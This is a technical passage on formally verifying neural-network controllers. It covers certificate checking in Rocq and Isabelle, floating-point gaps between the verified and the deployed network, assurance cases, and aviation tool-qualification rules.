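Rocq users already check small Farkas certificates when they call `lra`, a tactic that proves linear facts about real numbers. It comes from Frédéric Besson's Micromega package. An unproved search finds the multipliers, and a checker proved correct in Rocq confirms them. The vancomycin proof of Daggitt and colleagues calls `lra` 25 times, on goals that involve only a few inequalities. But one leaf for an ACAS Xu network can involve 605 equations, so `lra` is better evidence that the method is sound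 than that it will scale.

SMTCoq also handles case splits. Its Rocq checker accepts certificates from SAT solvers, which handle pure true-or-false logic, and from SMT solvers. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic works similarly for fixed-width binary numbers. It translates the goal into a SAT problem, calls a solver, and runs a proved checker on the solver's certificate. It runs the checker as compiled code for speed, and Lean records this as an axiom. A Marabou tree is simpler than the certificates these tools accept, but it contains many more large numbers.

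The closest precedent for checking the arithmetic is Flyspeck, the formal proof of Thomas Hales's theorem on the densest packing of spheres. Part of the proof required bounds on tens of thousands of linear programs. Alexey Solovyev and Hales obtained multipliers from an ordinary solver, adjusted them to remove the effects of rounding, and had the proof assistant HOL Light check the resulting bounds. The average ACAS Xu certificate from 2022 had about 12,900 leaves, each a linear problem, so a few such certificates contain about as many problems as Flyspeck checked. The number of leaves alone shouldn't make checking impractical, but the problems differ in size and density, so the comparison doesn't predict the running time.

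A team whose controller is about the size of the car's could reasonably try to build a Rocq checker today. The easy direction of the Farkas lemma has a short proof, Rocq already has the necessary arithmetic and fast evaluation, and the certificate should take only a few megabytes. For ACAS Xu, loading the certificate into Rocq may be harder than checking it.

### Defining the network

All of this requires `controller` to have a definition. If it has only a name and a type, no certificate can turn ψ into a theorem, because Rocq has no definition to connect the query to.

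When the network is tiny, defining it is easy and a certificate is unnecessary. The toy network and its property fit in a few lines:

```
Definition toy (x1 x2 : R) :=
  Rmax (-2 * Rmax (x1 - x2) 0) 0.

Theorem toy_safe : forall x1 x2,
  2 <= x1 <= 3 -> -1 <= x2 <= 1 -> toy x1 x2 < 1/4.
Proof.
  intros. unfold toy, Rmax.
  repeat destruct Rle_dec; lra.
Qed.
```

The last line splits on every ReLU and uses `lra` to prove each case. The theorem needs no axiom about the network and no outside verifier. But the proof covers every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, so the time needed to check it can double with each extra node.

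For the car, a controller with 32 ReLUs in one hidden layer would have 129 weights and constants, less than a page of numbers. An ACAS Xu network has about 100 times as many. The user should also seal the network's definition so that ordinary tactics don't unfold it. Otherwise a routine simplification step may expand every weight.

People have defined trained networks in several assistants, for different purposes:

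- *Rocq.* Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved that a network's error rate on new data is probably close to its error rate on the training data. This is a statistical statement and wouldn't provide a ψ, which has to hold for every input in a region.
- *Isabelle/HOL.* Brucker and Stell (2023), in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, imported networks trained in TensorFlow and proved properties of small classifiers.
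- *Imandra.* Desmartin (2022), in *CheckINN*, proposed using Imandra as a common environment for properties that would otherwise each need a specialised verifier. Networks in Imandra are ordinary programs, so users can run them, prove things about them and search for counterexamples.
- *Lean.* TorchLean gives a network one definition for both running it and proving things about it, and can check bounds from an outside verifier against that definition. Of the four, it comes closest to making an imported verification result a theorem about a defined network.

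Imandra already has a checker that has been proved correct, as well as executable networks. Daggitt and colleagues envisage combining them so that Vehicle's Imandra users could import Marabou's proofs instead of relying on an axiom.

Defining the network also prevents stale axioms. The theorem is about the weights in the file, so if engineers retrain the network and regenerate the definition, Rocq has to check a new certificate. If they forget to regenerate it, the theorem remains true of the old weights, and someone has to notice that the car now uses different ones.

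Someone must also decide what the ONNX file means before writing the definition. This is straightforward for a plain ReLU network, which contains only matrix products, sums and max(x, 0). However, ONNX has no formal semantics, which matters for more complicated operators. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a working group has begun to define a profile of ONNX for safety-related systems, but in 2025 they still called its work embryonic.

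### Instantiating an Isabelle locale

Vehicle's Isabelle export is ready for such a theorem. Its locale for the car is called `WindControllerSpec`. Suppose the user has defined the real network as `car_net` and proved ψ for it in a theorem called `car_net_safe`, by running a certificate checker in Isabelle. The last step would look roughly like this:

```
interpretation car: WindControllerSpec car_net
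  by unfold_locales (rule car_net_safe)
```

Isabelle replaces `controller` with `car_net` throughout the locale and requires a proof of the locale's assumption, which `car_net_safe` supplies. If the locale contains a theorem called `stays_on_road`, the user also gets `car.stays_on_road` without editing the original proof. The new theorem is about the defined network and no longer has ψ as a premise.

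If the checker ran through `eval`, `thm_oracles car.stays_on_road` will list that evaluation. With the current export, the command's output does not mention Marabou.

### Running a proved checker outside

A certificate of several hundred megabytes may be too large for a proof assistant to hold, but the user can still run a checker that has been proved correct outside the assistant. Rocq can translate a function such as `check` into OCaml, which an ordinary compiler turns into a fast program that reads the certificate from disk.

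This has worked for SAT solvers, even on very large proofs. In 2016, a solver produced a 200-terabyte proof that if each whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later confirmed the proof with a checker that they had proved correct in Rocq (then called Coq) and translated into OCaml.

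The result has to re-enter the system proof as an axiom, because the kernel didn't see the run. But the axiom can be much narrower than ψ. If the network and the query are defined in Rocq, the user can assume only that some certificate passes:

```
Axiom accepted_1 : exists t, check query1 t = true.
```

Rocq can then derive ψ through `check_sound` and the connecting lemma. The certificate stays on disk, and the trusted base gains the translation to OCaml, the compiler, and the code that reads the query and the certificate, but not Marabou. If somebody writes the axiom without a successful run and the query has a solution, the axiom contradicts `check_sound` and makes the theory inconsistent, so the build should generate the axiom only when the checker succeeds.

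If the network is too large to define in Rocq, a checker that has been proved correct can still support the plain axiom ψ. The user then also has to trust whatever turned the network file and the property into a query. The Imandra checker could support the axiom in the Rocq proof about the car in this way.

### Computing the bounds without a verifier

A program that computes bounds on a network's outputs can be proved correct, and then no certificate is necessary. The simplest such program propagates intervals through the network layer by layer. For the toy query, it puts b₁ between 1 and 4, b₂ between −8 and −2, and the output at 0, which is enough to settle the query. In Rocq, the user would prove by induction over the layers that the true value of every node is inside its interval, and then evaluate the program.

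Interval arithmetic works badly for the car because it doesn't track how values are related. Even for a perfect controller, which outputs −2x₀ + x₁, the program calculates separate ranges for the output and for 2x₀ − x₁, each from −9.75 to 9.75. Their sum is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of −19.5 to 19.5, far outside the limit of 1.25.

Dividing the readings into small squares tightens the bound. On a square with sides of length s, the two intervals allow a miss of up to 3s. With 16 squares along each side of the region, s is 0.40625 and the bound is about 1.22, which is just small enough, so the perfect controller needs 256 squares. A trained network would need more, because it has real error and the intervals also widen inside the network. A program that tracks linear bounds, as CROWN does, can cancel much of the common part, but its soundness proof is longer.

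*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) instead describes a certifier written in Dafny, a language whose tools use an SMT solver to prove that code meets its specification. The certifier checks whether a small change to an input could change the network's classification. It relies on a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Suppose the top class's score leads the next by 1.0, and this lead can shrink by at most 8 times the size of the input change. Then a change of size 0.12 can't alter the classification, because it shrinks the lead by at most 0.96.

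Earlier, unproved certifiers often estimated such limits by *power iteration*, which looks for the input direction that a layer stretches most. No direction is stretched by more than the true maximum, so the estimate approaches it from below. If the true factor in the example were 8.5 and the program stopped at 8, it would certify a change of 0.12 that could shrink the lead by 1.02. The group showed that this kind of flaw made existing certifiers exploitable, and instead used a method that always gives an upper bound.

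Their program certifies individual classifications, while ψ has to cover a whole region. If the network has few inputs, a user can cover the region with the kind of grid already described for the car. The car's grid has 106,276 points at a spacing of 0.02. A network with one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs needs 96 multiplications at each point, or about 10 million in all. Compiled evaluation in Rocq should be able to do this in exact arithmetic. The user would have to prove the limit on how fast the miss changes and the argument about the grid, but could then obtain ψ for the car without Marabou, a certificate or an axiom about the network.

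## Whether the proof applies to the network that actually runs

Even a perfect certificate proves ψ only for the network as a function on real numbers. The car's computer evaluates the network with rounded numbers, and the rounded computation can violate a property that the exact function satisfies.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). On the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 when x is 0.000003 larger. Adding 1 to the larger x gives a number halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it up, which makes the denominator slightly too large. A proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases would be correct, but the program would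 still violate the property.

### How the order of additions changes a result

As the earlier example with 10¹⁶ showed, reordering a three-term sum can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, this already happens at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, because the next number that the format can represent is 2 larger. Working from left to right, a 32-bit program therefore computes:

- 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0
- 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

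In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders of addition give 1. With numbers of ordinary size, the order changes the result only slightly. For example, a 64-bit program computes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 as either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair it adds first.

A node with 100 inputs adds about 100 terms, and the software determines the order. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and libraries may split them differently on different chips. The same ONNX file can therefore compute slightly different functions on different machines. On some hardware, even the same input can give different outputs on different runs.

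### Evidence from running networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave early evidence that differences between the verified network and the running one matter. They trained two image classifiers and used the verifier MIPVerify to find images it verified as robust. They then adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier only just accepted it, and looked for a small change that altered the classification anyway. They tested 32 images for each classifier with five ways of running the networks in PyTorch, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these 82, 32 involved a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors than the other four.

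The images were deliberately borderline, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images. MIPVerify's own rounding may also have contributed to some of the failures.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the exact function, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce. They built versions of one handwritten-digit classifier with hidden behaviour that depended on the precision or order of certain additions. These versions classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the hidden behaviour off and 0.11% with it on. For one version on a graphics processor, processing ten images at a time instead of one turned the hidden behaviour off.

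The group tested ten verifier configurations on 100 images. Each configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four networks it was tested on. In one of the networks where all ten configurations missed it, the behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments tested. The experiment used a single small network that the researchers had deliberately altered, so, like the earlier attack on MIPVerify, it matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the network's supplier.

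Checking certificates in exact fractions would not solve this problem. The version that fails in 32-bit arithmetic works correctly in exact arithmetic. Rocq could therefore rightly accept a certificate for the exact function, even though the deployed network would misclassify almost every image.

### Proving a tighter property

One remedy is to prove that the computed output always stays within some ε of the exact output. For the car, the verifier must then show that the exact network's miss is below 1.25 − ε instead of 1.25. The computed miss is then below 1.25, so the running program satisfies ψ. The system proof covers every function that satisfies ψ, so it applies to the program unchanged.

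The value of ε needs its own proof, because a guessed margin gives no guarantee. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying an image for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness up to 0.09999.

A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the error for any order of additions. If a program adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic without overflow or underflow, its error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For the three-term sum above, the bound is about 6, and both answers are well within that distance of the exact sum.

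For a typical small network, the bound is much better. Suppose the car's controller has one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and its rescaled inputs are between 0 and 1. Suppose also that its hidden weights and constants are at most 4 in size, its output weights at most 1 and its output constant at most 4. Then:

1. Each hidden value is at most 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.
2. The absolute values of the 33 terms in the output add up to at most 32 × 12 + 4 = 388.
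3. The error in adding them is at most about 33 × 2⁻²⁴ × 388, or 0.0008.
4. Rounding in the hidden layer and the rescaled readings adds less than 0.0001.

An ε of 0.001 is therefore enough, and the verifier should check 1.249. The user can prove this bound in Rocq with Flocq, a library that defines floating-point arithmetic.

Reducing the weights to 8 bits is a much larger change. With 256 levels between −1 and 1, each output weight can move by about 0.004, which could shift the output by 32 × 12 × 0.004, or about 1.5, more than the whole allowance of 1.25. The team should give the verifier the network with its weights already rounded, so that ε has to cover only errors from the arithmetic.

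If a controller chooses the highest-scoring of a few actions, and every score can be wrong by up to ε, its choice can flip wherever the two highest scores are within 2ε of each other. Both actions must be safe at those inputs.

### Errors in the whole control loop

Sensor and steering errors also use up part of the allowance. The car's allowance was R − D − 3E, where E is the largest sensor error. An 8-bit sensor covering −4 to 4 rounds each reading by up to 1/64. If the original limit of 0.25 doesn't include this rounding, E rises to about 0.266 and the allowance falls to about 1.203. If the steering can also miss the commanded change in velocity by 0.05, about 1.153 is left for the controller. The verifier must also check a slightly larger region, up to 3.266.

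*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives a general method for such calculations. It extends the earlier work with control envelopes, which are rules that allow a range of safe actions in each state. It treats control as a game in which one player picks the action and the other picks the worst errors within given limits. An envelope is *robust* if the first player can always keep the system safe.

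One of their examples is a robot at distance p from a wall, whose controller sets its speed towards the wall to M − 100/(p + 10) for one time unit. With M = 10, the speed at the wall is exactly 0, and the robot is provably safe in real arithmetic. But if the computed speed is even slightly too high, the robot hits the wall. With M = 9.5, it starts to back away before reaching the wall. The worst case is then:

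1. The robot is at the wall, but the sensor reads 0.25.
2. The formula gives a speed of about −0.256, which is away from the wall.
3. An output error of 0.25 changes this to about −0.006, which is still away from the wall.

Teuber and colleagues proved that this version stays safe for all time with both errors, provided the robot can reverse. If it can only move forward or stop, an error at the wall can always push it forward, and no controller can prevent the collision.

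Their cruise-control envelope from the earlier work had a similar flaw, because it assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. They revised the envelope and proved the new one robust. A tool called Daisy then chose a fixed-point format for each number, with a fixed number of binary places, and generated code whose error stays within the proved limit. These are the times for their four networks:

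| Network | Verification, exact | Verification with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1 min | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h |

Allowing for errors therefore added at most a few minutes to verification, but reducing the number of bits was harder. The continuous cruise-control network could tolerate an error of 1.0 in its acceleration, but Daisy used 31 or 32 bits for each number, probably because worst-case errors add up across more than 12,000 parameters.

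The guarantee depends on the prover KeYmaera X, Daisy, the network verifier and the hardware compiler all being correct. Importing it into Rocq would add all four to the trusted base.

### Verifying the code or the quantised network

A team can also verify the running program directly, without needing an ε. If the program always adds in the same known order, a verifier can propagate bounds through the network in that order and at the program's precision. Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds are practically sound if they also follow the program's rounding rules. The method doesn't apply to hardware that changes the order from run to run.

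General tools for verifying C code cannot yet reliably verify whole neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

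*Quantised* networks use low-precision numbers. If they run on integers and no sum overflows, the order of additions doesn't affect the result. But the rounding between layers creates many more cases to check than a ReLU does. Teuber and colleagues note that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which most complexity theorists believe is harder than NP-complete.

A team can test every input to a controller as small as the car's. Two 12-bit readings have about 16.8 million combinations, which take under five hours to test at 1,000 runs per second. Running them all on the car's own computer tests the compiled program and the chip together, provided that the same input always gives the same output. The system proof then has to state that the sensor delivers only these values and include their rounding in its error limit. The vancomycin network's five inputs would have 2⁶⁰ combinations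 at 12 bits each, far too many to test.

### What ONNX and VNN-LIB 2.0 define

The exact function also needs a formal definition, which ONNX still doesn't provide. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the working group on a profile for safety-related systems had announced no release date by 2026. ONNX files also leave out implementation details needed to predict a rounded result, such as the order of additions.

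The new version of the query language works around this by treating the meaning of the model as a parameter. A *network theory* lists what a model format must supply, including its number types, its arithmetic and the function that each model computes. Roy and colleagues define the grammar, typing rules and meaning of queries in terms of this list, so only the network theory has to change when ONNX does. They formalised the whole standard in Agda.

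In the new language, the main part of the car's first query would look roughly like this:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input Z real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (<= (+ (- (* 16.0 Z[0]) (* 8.0 Z[1])) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The full query would also limit the inputs. The word `real` means that the verifier may analyse the exact function and that its answer may not hold for the running program. Writing `float32` instead makes the query about 32-bit arithmetic. Version 1.0 had no way to express this choice, so two verifiers could assume different arithmetic for the same file.

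The query language doesn't allow mixed types, so in a `float32` query the sum in the last line also uses 32-bit arithmetic. ψ, however, is about the exact miss. A margin of about a millionth would cover the difference.

Someone still has to write a network theory for each version of ONNX. The theory must assign a single function to each model, which doesn't suit hardware that gives different outputs for the same input. The query doesn't name the ONNX version, which the verifier reads from the model file, so the proof's records should include both versions. A standard format for certificates is only a proposal so far.

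### From the file to the chip

The hash in Vehicle's cache identifies `controller.onnx`, but the car runs a program that a converter or compiler produced from that file. The compiler may have merged layers, reordered sums or replaced 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones. The hash stays the same if an engineer changes a compiler setting or installs an outdated program by mistake.

A team can also record a hash of the compiled program, along with the compiler's version and settings. The car can then check its installed program against that hash at start-up. This catches a wrong installation, but it doesn't show that the compiler preserved the network's behaviour. For networks written in C, the CompCert compiler offers much stronger evidence, because its developers proved in Rocq that the compiled code behaves like the source, including its floating-point arithmetic. The proof still assumes that the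 chip follows its specification.

Testing the actual device also helps. If the car's computer and an exact calculation differ by more than ε on any input, some step between the file and the chip has gone wrong. Agreement on a sample of inputs is weaker evidence, because an error may still occur on inputs outside the sample.

### Assumptions about wind, sensors and time

The car's theorem assumes that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step. No certificate for the network can support this assumption, because it is about weather. The proof shows that the sum of position, velocity and wind stays below 2 before each gust. If that sum is 1.9 and the wind shifts by 1.5, the car ends up at 3.4, off the road. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to that journey. Weather records can support the limit, but gusts larger than any on record may be possible.

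The sensor limit is just as important. Suppose the sensor sticks at 0 and a single gust raises the wind speed to 1. A perfect controller detects no movement and does nothing, so the car drifts to 1, 2, 3 and then 4, leaving the road on the fourth step even though the network has satisfied ψ throughout.

The model of motion is also a simplification. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that continuous equations would describe the car better than separate steps. Their theorem covers the car's position only at the end of each step, so a gust that pushed it off the road and back within a step would not violate the theorem. The model also assumes that the controller responds at every step.

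The proof derives the limit of 3.25 on the readings from these assumptions, so a reading of 3.3 shows that something has already failed, such as the wind limit, the sensor or the program. From then on, the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will recover.

The car can detect some failures earlier by estimating each wind shift. The estimate is the newest reading, minus twice the previous one, plus the one before that, minus the controller's last output. Sensor errors can change this estimate by at most 4 × 0.25 = 1, so an estimate above 2 means the car is outside the theorem's conditions, even if it is still in the middle of the road.

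## Choosing how far to close the gap in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, such as "the car stays on the road", an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, evidence for each, and the doubts that the evidence leaves open. A Rocq theorem can be very strong evidence for one of the smaller claims. But it can't show that the wind limit is realistic or that the mechanics installed the right program, so a team has to decide how much effort to put into the network property compared with everything else.

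### Six ways to support ψ

| Option | What it removes from the trusted base | Cost | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared axiom with a reproducible record | Nothing, but other people can repeat the run | Saving the command, parameters, versions, logs and hashes | Prototypes, networks that change every week, and systems with another safeguard behind the network |
| Second verifier | The need for one particular verifier to be right | Another run, and sometimes an edited model file | The main worry is a plain bug, and the two tools share little code |
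| Certificate with the tool's own checker | The verifier's search | Slower runs, much more memory and fewer supported networks | Small networks from a trusted source, with some margin in ψ |
| Certificate with a verified checker outside the prover | The search, and coding or rounding errors in the checker | Several times the search time with the Imandra checker, and only for small certificates | The axiom has to stay, but reviewers won't accept an unproved checker |
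| Reflection inside the prover | The verifier, its file reader and the query compiler | Proving a checker correct and defining the network in the prover | Small controllers in products that will stay in use for years |
| Bounds computed by a verified program | The same as reflection, if the prover runs the program on a defined network | Loose bounds, and a cost that rises steeply with the number of inputs | Networks with two or three inputs, or properties with a wide margin |

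For a small ReLU controller, Marabou's certificates and its own checker probably give the most assurance for the effort, because both already exist. Moving from there to reflection takes much more work, and the main benefit is removing the translation between tools.

Suppliers may also offer something different called a "neural certificate". Daggitt and colleagues use the term for a second network trained to act as, for example, a barrier function, which is a score meant to separate the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. They point out that this second network is itself unverified. A reviewer should therefore treat it as one more thing to prove.

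### Two views of an unchecked answer

Daggitt and colleagues accept an axiom for now. They consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant unlikely, and they expect to integrate certificates "seamlessly" later. A team loses little by starting with an axiom, because the long proof about wind and velocity stays the same whatever supports ψ. An axiom is also at least easy to find in a listing.

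The opposite view comes from *proof-carrying code*, an idea that George Necula introduced in the 1990s. The supplier of a program sends a proof with it, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's tools. Komendantskaya wants the same for programs that contain neural networks, partly because attackers can exploit a verifier's errors. Anyone who holds this view would not base a safety claim on an UNSAT result that comes without a proof, since the recipient would have to trust the supplier.

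The three discrepancies in the published files for the car and the vancomycin device are a good test of both views. The missing brackets in `normalise` and the swapped rates may be misprints. The third discrepancy is a small gap between what Marabou proved and what the vancomycin theorem needs. A certificate for Marabou's answers would have exposed none of them, because Marabou may have answered every query correctly. But they also make it harder to accept that a mismatch is unlikely. Reflection would probably have caught the brackets and the rates, since Rocq would build the queries from its own definitions and reject a certificate for different queries. Trying to apply the theorem to the trained network would be enough to expose the third, without a certificate.

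A team can choose by roughly estimating the chance of each error. As an invented example, suppose the chance is 2% for a translation error, 0.6% for a false UNSAT and 1% for a wrong program in the car. The chance of at least one error is then at most 3.6%. A checked certificate could reduce this to 3%, while a day of tests that catches half of all translation errors would reduce it to 2.6%, so the team should run the tests first. If the network came from a supplier who profits from a pass, the team might put the chance of a false UNSAT at 10%. The certificate would then cut the total from 13% to 3%, while the tests would only cut it to 12%.

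A research group that retrains its network every week is most likely to end up with a stale or mistranslated property. Vehicle's cache helps more with stale properties than a certificate would. A team whose fortieth network has just passed by a narrow margin should worry about a false UNSAT, even if everyone involved is honest.

A team can add certificates later only if Marabou can certify the network and Rocq can handle its definition. A team that plans to do this should choose a small ReLU network at the start, when the choice is easier to make.

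### The car's argument, line by line

The claim is that, on its intended routes, the car is on the road at the end of every step. With a bare axiom, the argument has seven lines:

1. *The wind shifts by at most 1 per step.* The evidence is weather records. A gust could be larger than any on record.
2. *The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.* The evidence is calibration tests. The sensor could stick.
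3. *The model describes the car's motion and timing.* The evidence is track tests. The controller could respond late, or a gust could come and go within a step.
4. *Any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the modelled car on the road.* The evidence is a theorem that Rocq's kernel has checked. A definition could be wrong, or the kernel could have a bug.
5. *ψ means the same in Rocq and in Marabou's queries.* The evidence is that Vehicle produced both from one specification, and that `normalise` passed a few tests. The compiler could have a bug.
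6. *The network in `controller.onnx` satisfies ψ.* The evidence is UNSAT for both queries, with a log and a hash. Either answer could be false.
7. *The program in the car computes the same function as the file.* The evidence is a build record and sample tests. Someone could have installed the wrong build.

Line 7 is false as written because the program rounds its numbers. Many published arguments assume this line without stating it. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most papers in the field implicitly extend a result about the ONNX model to the original implementation.

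The team can then strengthen the argument in stages:

| Addition | Lines that change | New evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates, with Marabou's checker | 6 | Every leaf of both proof trees passed | Rounding in the checker, or a fault in preprocessing |
| Verified checker outside Rocq | 6 | A checker with a soundness proof accepted both trees | Whether the queries describe the network in the file |
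| Verified checker inside Rocq, with the network defined there | 5 and 6 | ψ is a theorem about the defined network | Whether the definition matches the file |
| Finite-precision bound | 5, 6 and 7 | The exact miss is below 1.249, and the program stays within 0.001 of the exact output | Whether the compiler and chip follow the assumed arithmetic |

The bound of 0.001 comes from the previous section and applies to a controller with 32 ReLUs and weights of limited size. To use it, the team changes the limits in the two queries from 2.75 and 5.25 to 2.751 and 5.249, and proves that the two bounds together imply ψ for the running program. Line 7 then becomes "the program's output is within 0.001 of the file's", which, unlike the original line, can be true.

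Lines 1 to 4 are the same in every version. Line 4 covers every controller that satisfies ψ, and lines 1 to 3 are about weather, sensors and roads. If the sensor limit rests on two weeks of calibration in dry conditions, a month would be better spent testing the sensor in the rain than working on a certificate checker.

### How aviation treats software tools

Aviation has detailed rules on when engineers may rely on a software tool. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a team must *qualify* a tool if the tool replaces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it is fit for that use. A companion document, DO-330, describes the process and has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the harm the tool could do:

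- A code generator can put an error into the aircraft. For the most critical software, it needs TQL-1.
- A checking tool can only miss an error, so it usually needs TQL-5.
- If the team also uses the checking tool's result to skip other work, such as some of its tests, the tool needs TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software.

A neural-network verifier is a checking tool. The converter that turns `controller.onnx` into code for the car would be in the strictest group, unless someone verifies that code. These rules therefore require more effort on the converter than on the verifier, but most research on certificates is about the verifier.

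To meet TQL-5, the team only has to list what it needs the tool to do and test the tool against that list; the team doesn't have to examine the source code. A verifier could pass and still return a false UNSAT for a network the team didn't test.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets a team replace some tests with proofs. To do so, the team must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify that its method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption. The notation requirement is awkward for neural networks, because ONNX has no formal semantics and VNN-LIB had none before version 2.0. Listing the theorem's axioms is a good start on describing and justifying the assumptions.

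These documents predate machine learning in aircraft, and their replacements are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been publishing guidance in stages. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, sets numbered objectives for data, training and implementation, and lists which ones a team must meet again after a change. A team that moves an approved network to a new computer must meet all eleven implementation objectives again, but not the training objectives. A team that uses the network for a new purpose must meet nearly all the objectives again. Three objectives, which EASA calls "verification of verification", apply after every change. The car's argument is similar, in that line 7 must be justified again after a change of chip and line 1 after a move to a windier route.

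EASA (2026) took comments until August 12 on a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that may have no human present. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

An American body, SAE International, and a European one, EUROCAE, are jointly writing the industry's own standard, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, which is still a draft. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication and about 1,800 comments from the first ballot to address. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the target as December 31, 2026.

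The seventh draft of the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after installation, and only software up to Level C, whose failure would be serious but not hazardous or catastrophic. Manufacturers generally build today's collision-avoidance software to the stricter Level B, so networks like ACAS Xu, the field's most popular benchmark, would probably be excluded. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning won't be covered until a second issue, and EUROCAE doesn't expect even its supporting report on them until June 2027. Formal methods have a place in the standard, and EUROCAE (2025) announced a video with Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace on their use in it.

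A real car would come under other standards. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, and the draft ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### Whether a small checker can stand in for the verifier

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. EASA was discussing tools that use AI, and a verifier like Marabou does not use AI, but DO-178C already applies the same principle to ordinary tools. If a checker checks every UNSAT result, the team should be able to qualify the checker and leave the verifier unqualified.

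Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues set a precedent outside neural networks in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (2017). They prepared a qualification package for Kind 2, a tool that searches control software for violations of a property. They also showed that qualifying a checker for Kind 2's proof certificates could replace qualifying Kind 2 itself.

Komendantskaya says that for certificate checking to work, the checker must be much simpler than the verifier and come with strong guarantees that its code is correct. Marabou's C++ checker meets only the first condition. The Imandra checker meets both, at least for certificates without bound-tightening lemmas.

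EASA's conditions that the answer be verified "fully" and "independently" are harder to satisfy. Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, so its verdict is not very independent. Neither checker verifies the answer fully, because both start from a query that Marabou has already parsed and preprocessed. A small checker can therefore remove the need to qualify the search, but it removes the need to qualify the whole verifier only if it builds the query itself from the network file and ψ. Otherwise the team has to qualify or separately verify the code that builds the query.

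Even with a soundness proof, the authority would still expect written requirements for the checker and tests in the environment where the team uses it, and it might ask why Imandra can be trusted. Some authorities may find a few hundred lines of well-tested C++ with exact fractions easier to accept than a proved program in an unfamiliar prover. No aviation authority seems to have ruled on a certificate for a neural network, so a team should raise the question with its authority early.

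### Controllers, classifiers and language models

All of this requires a ψ with an exact region of inputs and an exact condition on the outputs. Controllers often have one. For instance, one ACAS Xu property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles and "approaching" as ranges of heading and speed.

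Image classifiers are harder to specify because nobody has a formula for the set of pictures a camera will see. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual substitute is a small region around each training picture. A proof then covers slightly altered versions of those pictures, which may not include a stop sign in thick fog.

For the open-ended behaviour of a large language model, there is no ψ to prove. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on what it means and who is asking, and no one can write that as inequalities on the model's outputs. Words are also a poor fit for verifiers, which work on continuous ranges. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this problem for an input that can only be "yes" or "no". Treating the two values as separate cases is exact, but verification takes much more computation as the number of options grows. Users therefore commonly allow every number from 0 to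 1, which includes meaningless inputs such as 0.97. A language model has far more options than this example because it chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every position.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using this style of argument for AI in general. Each system would have a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings (a "world model"), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. The car's proof has all three on a tiny scale.

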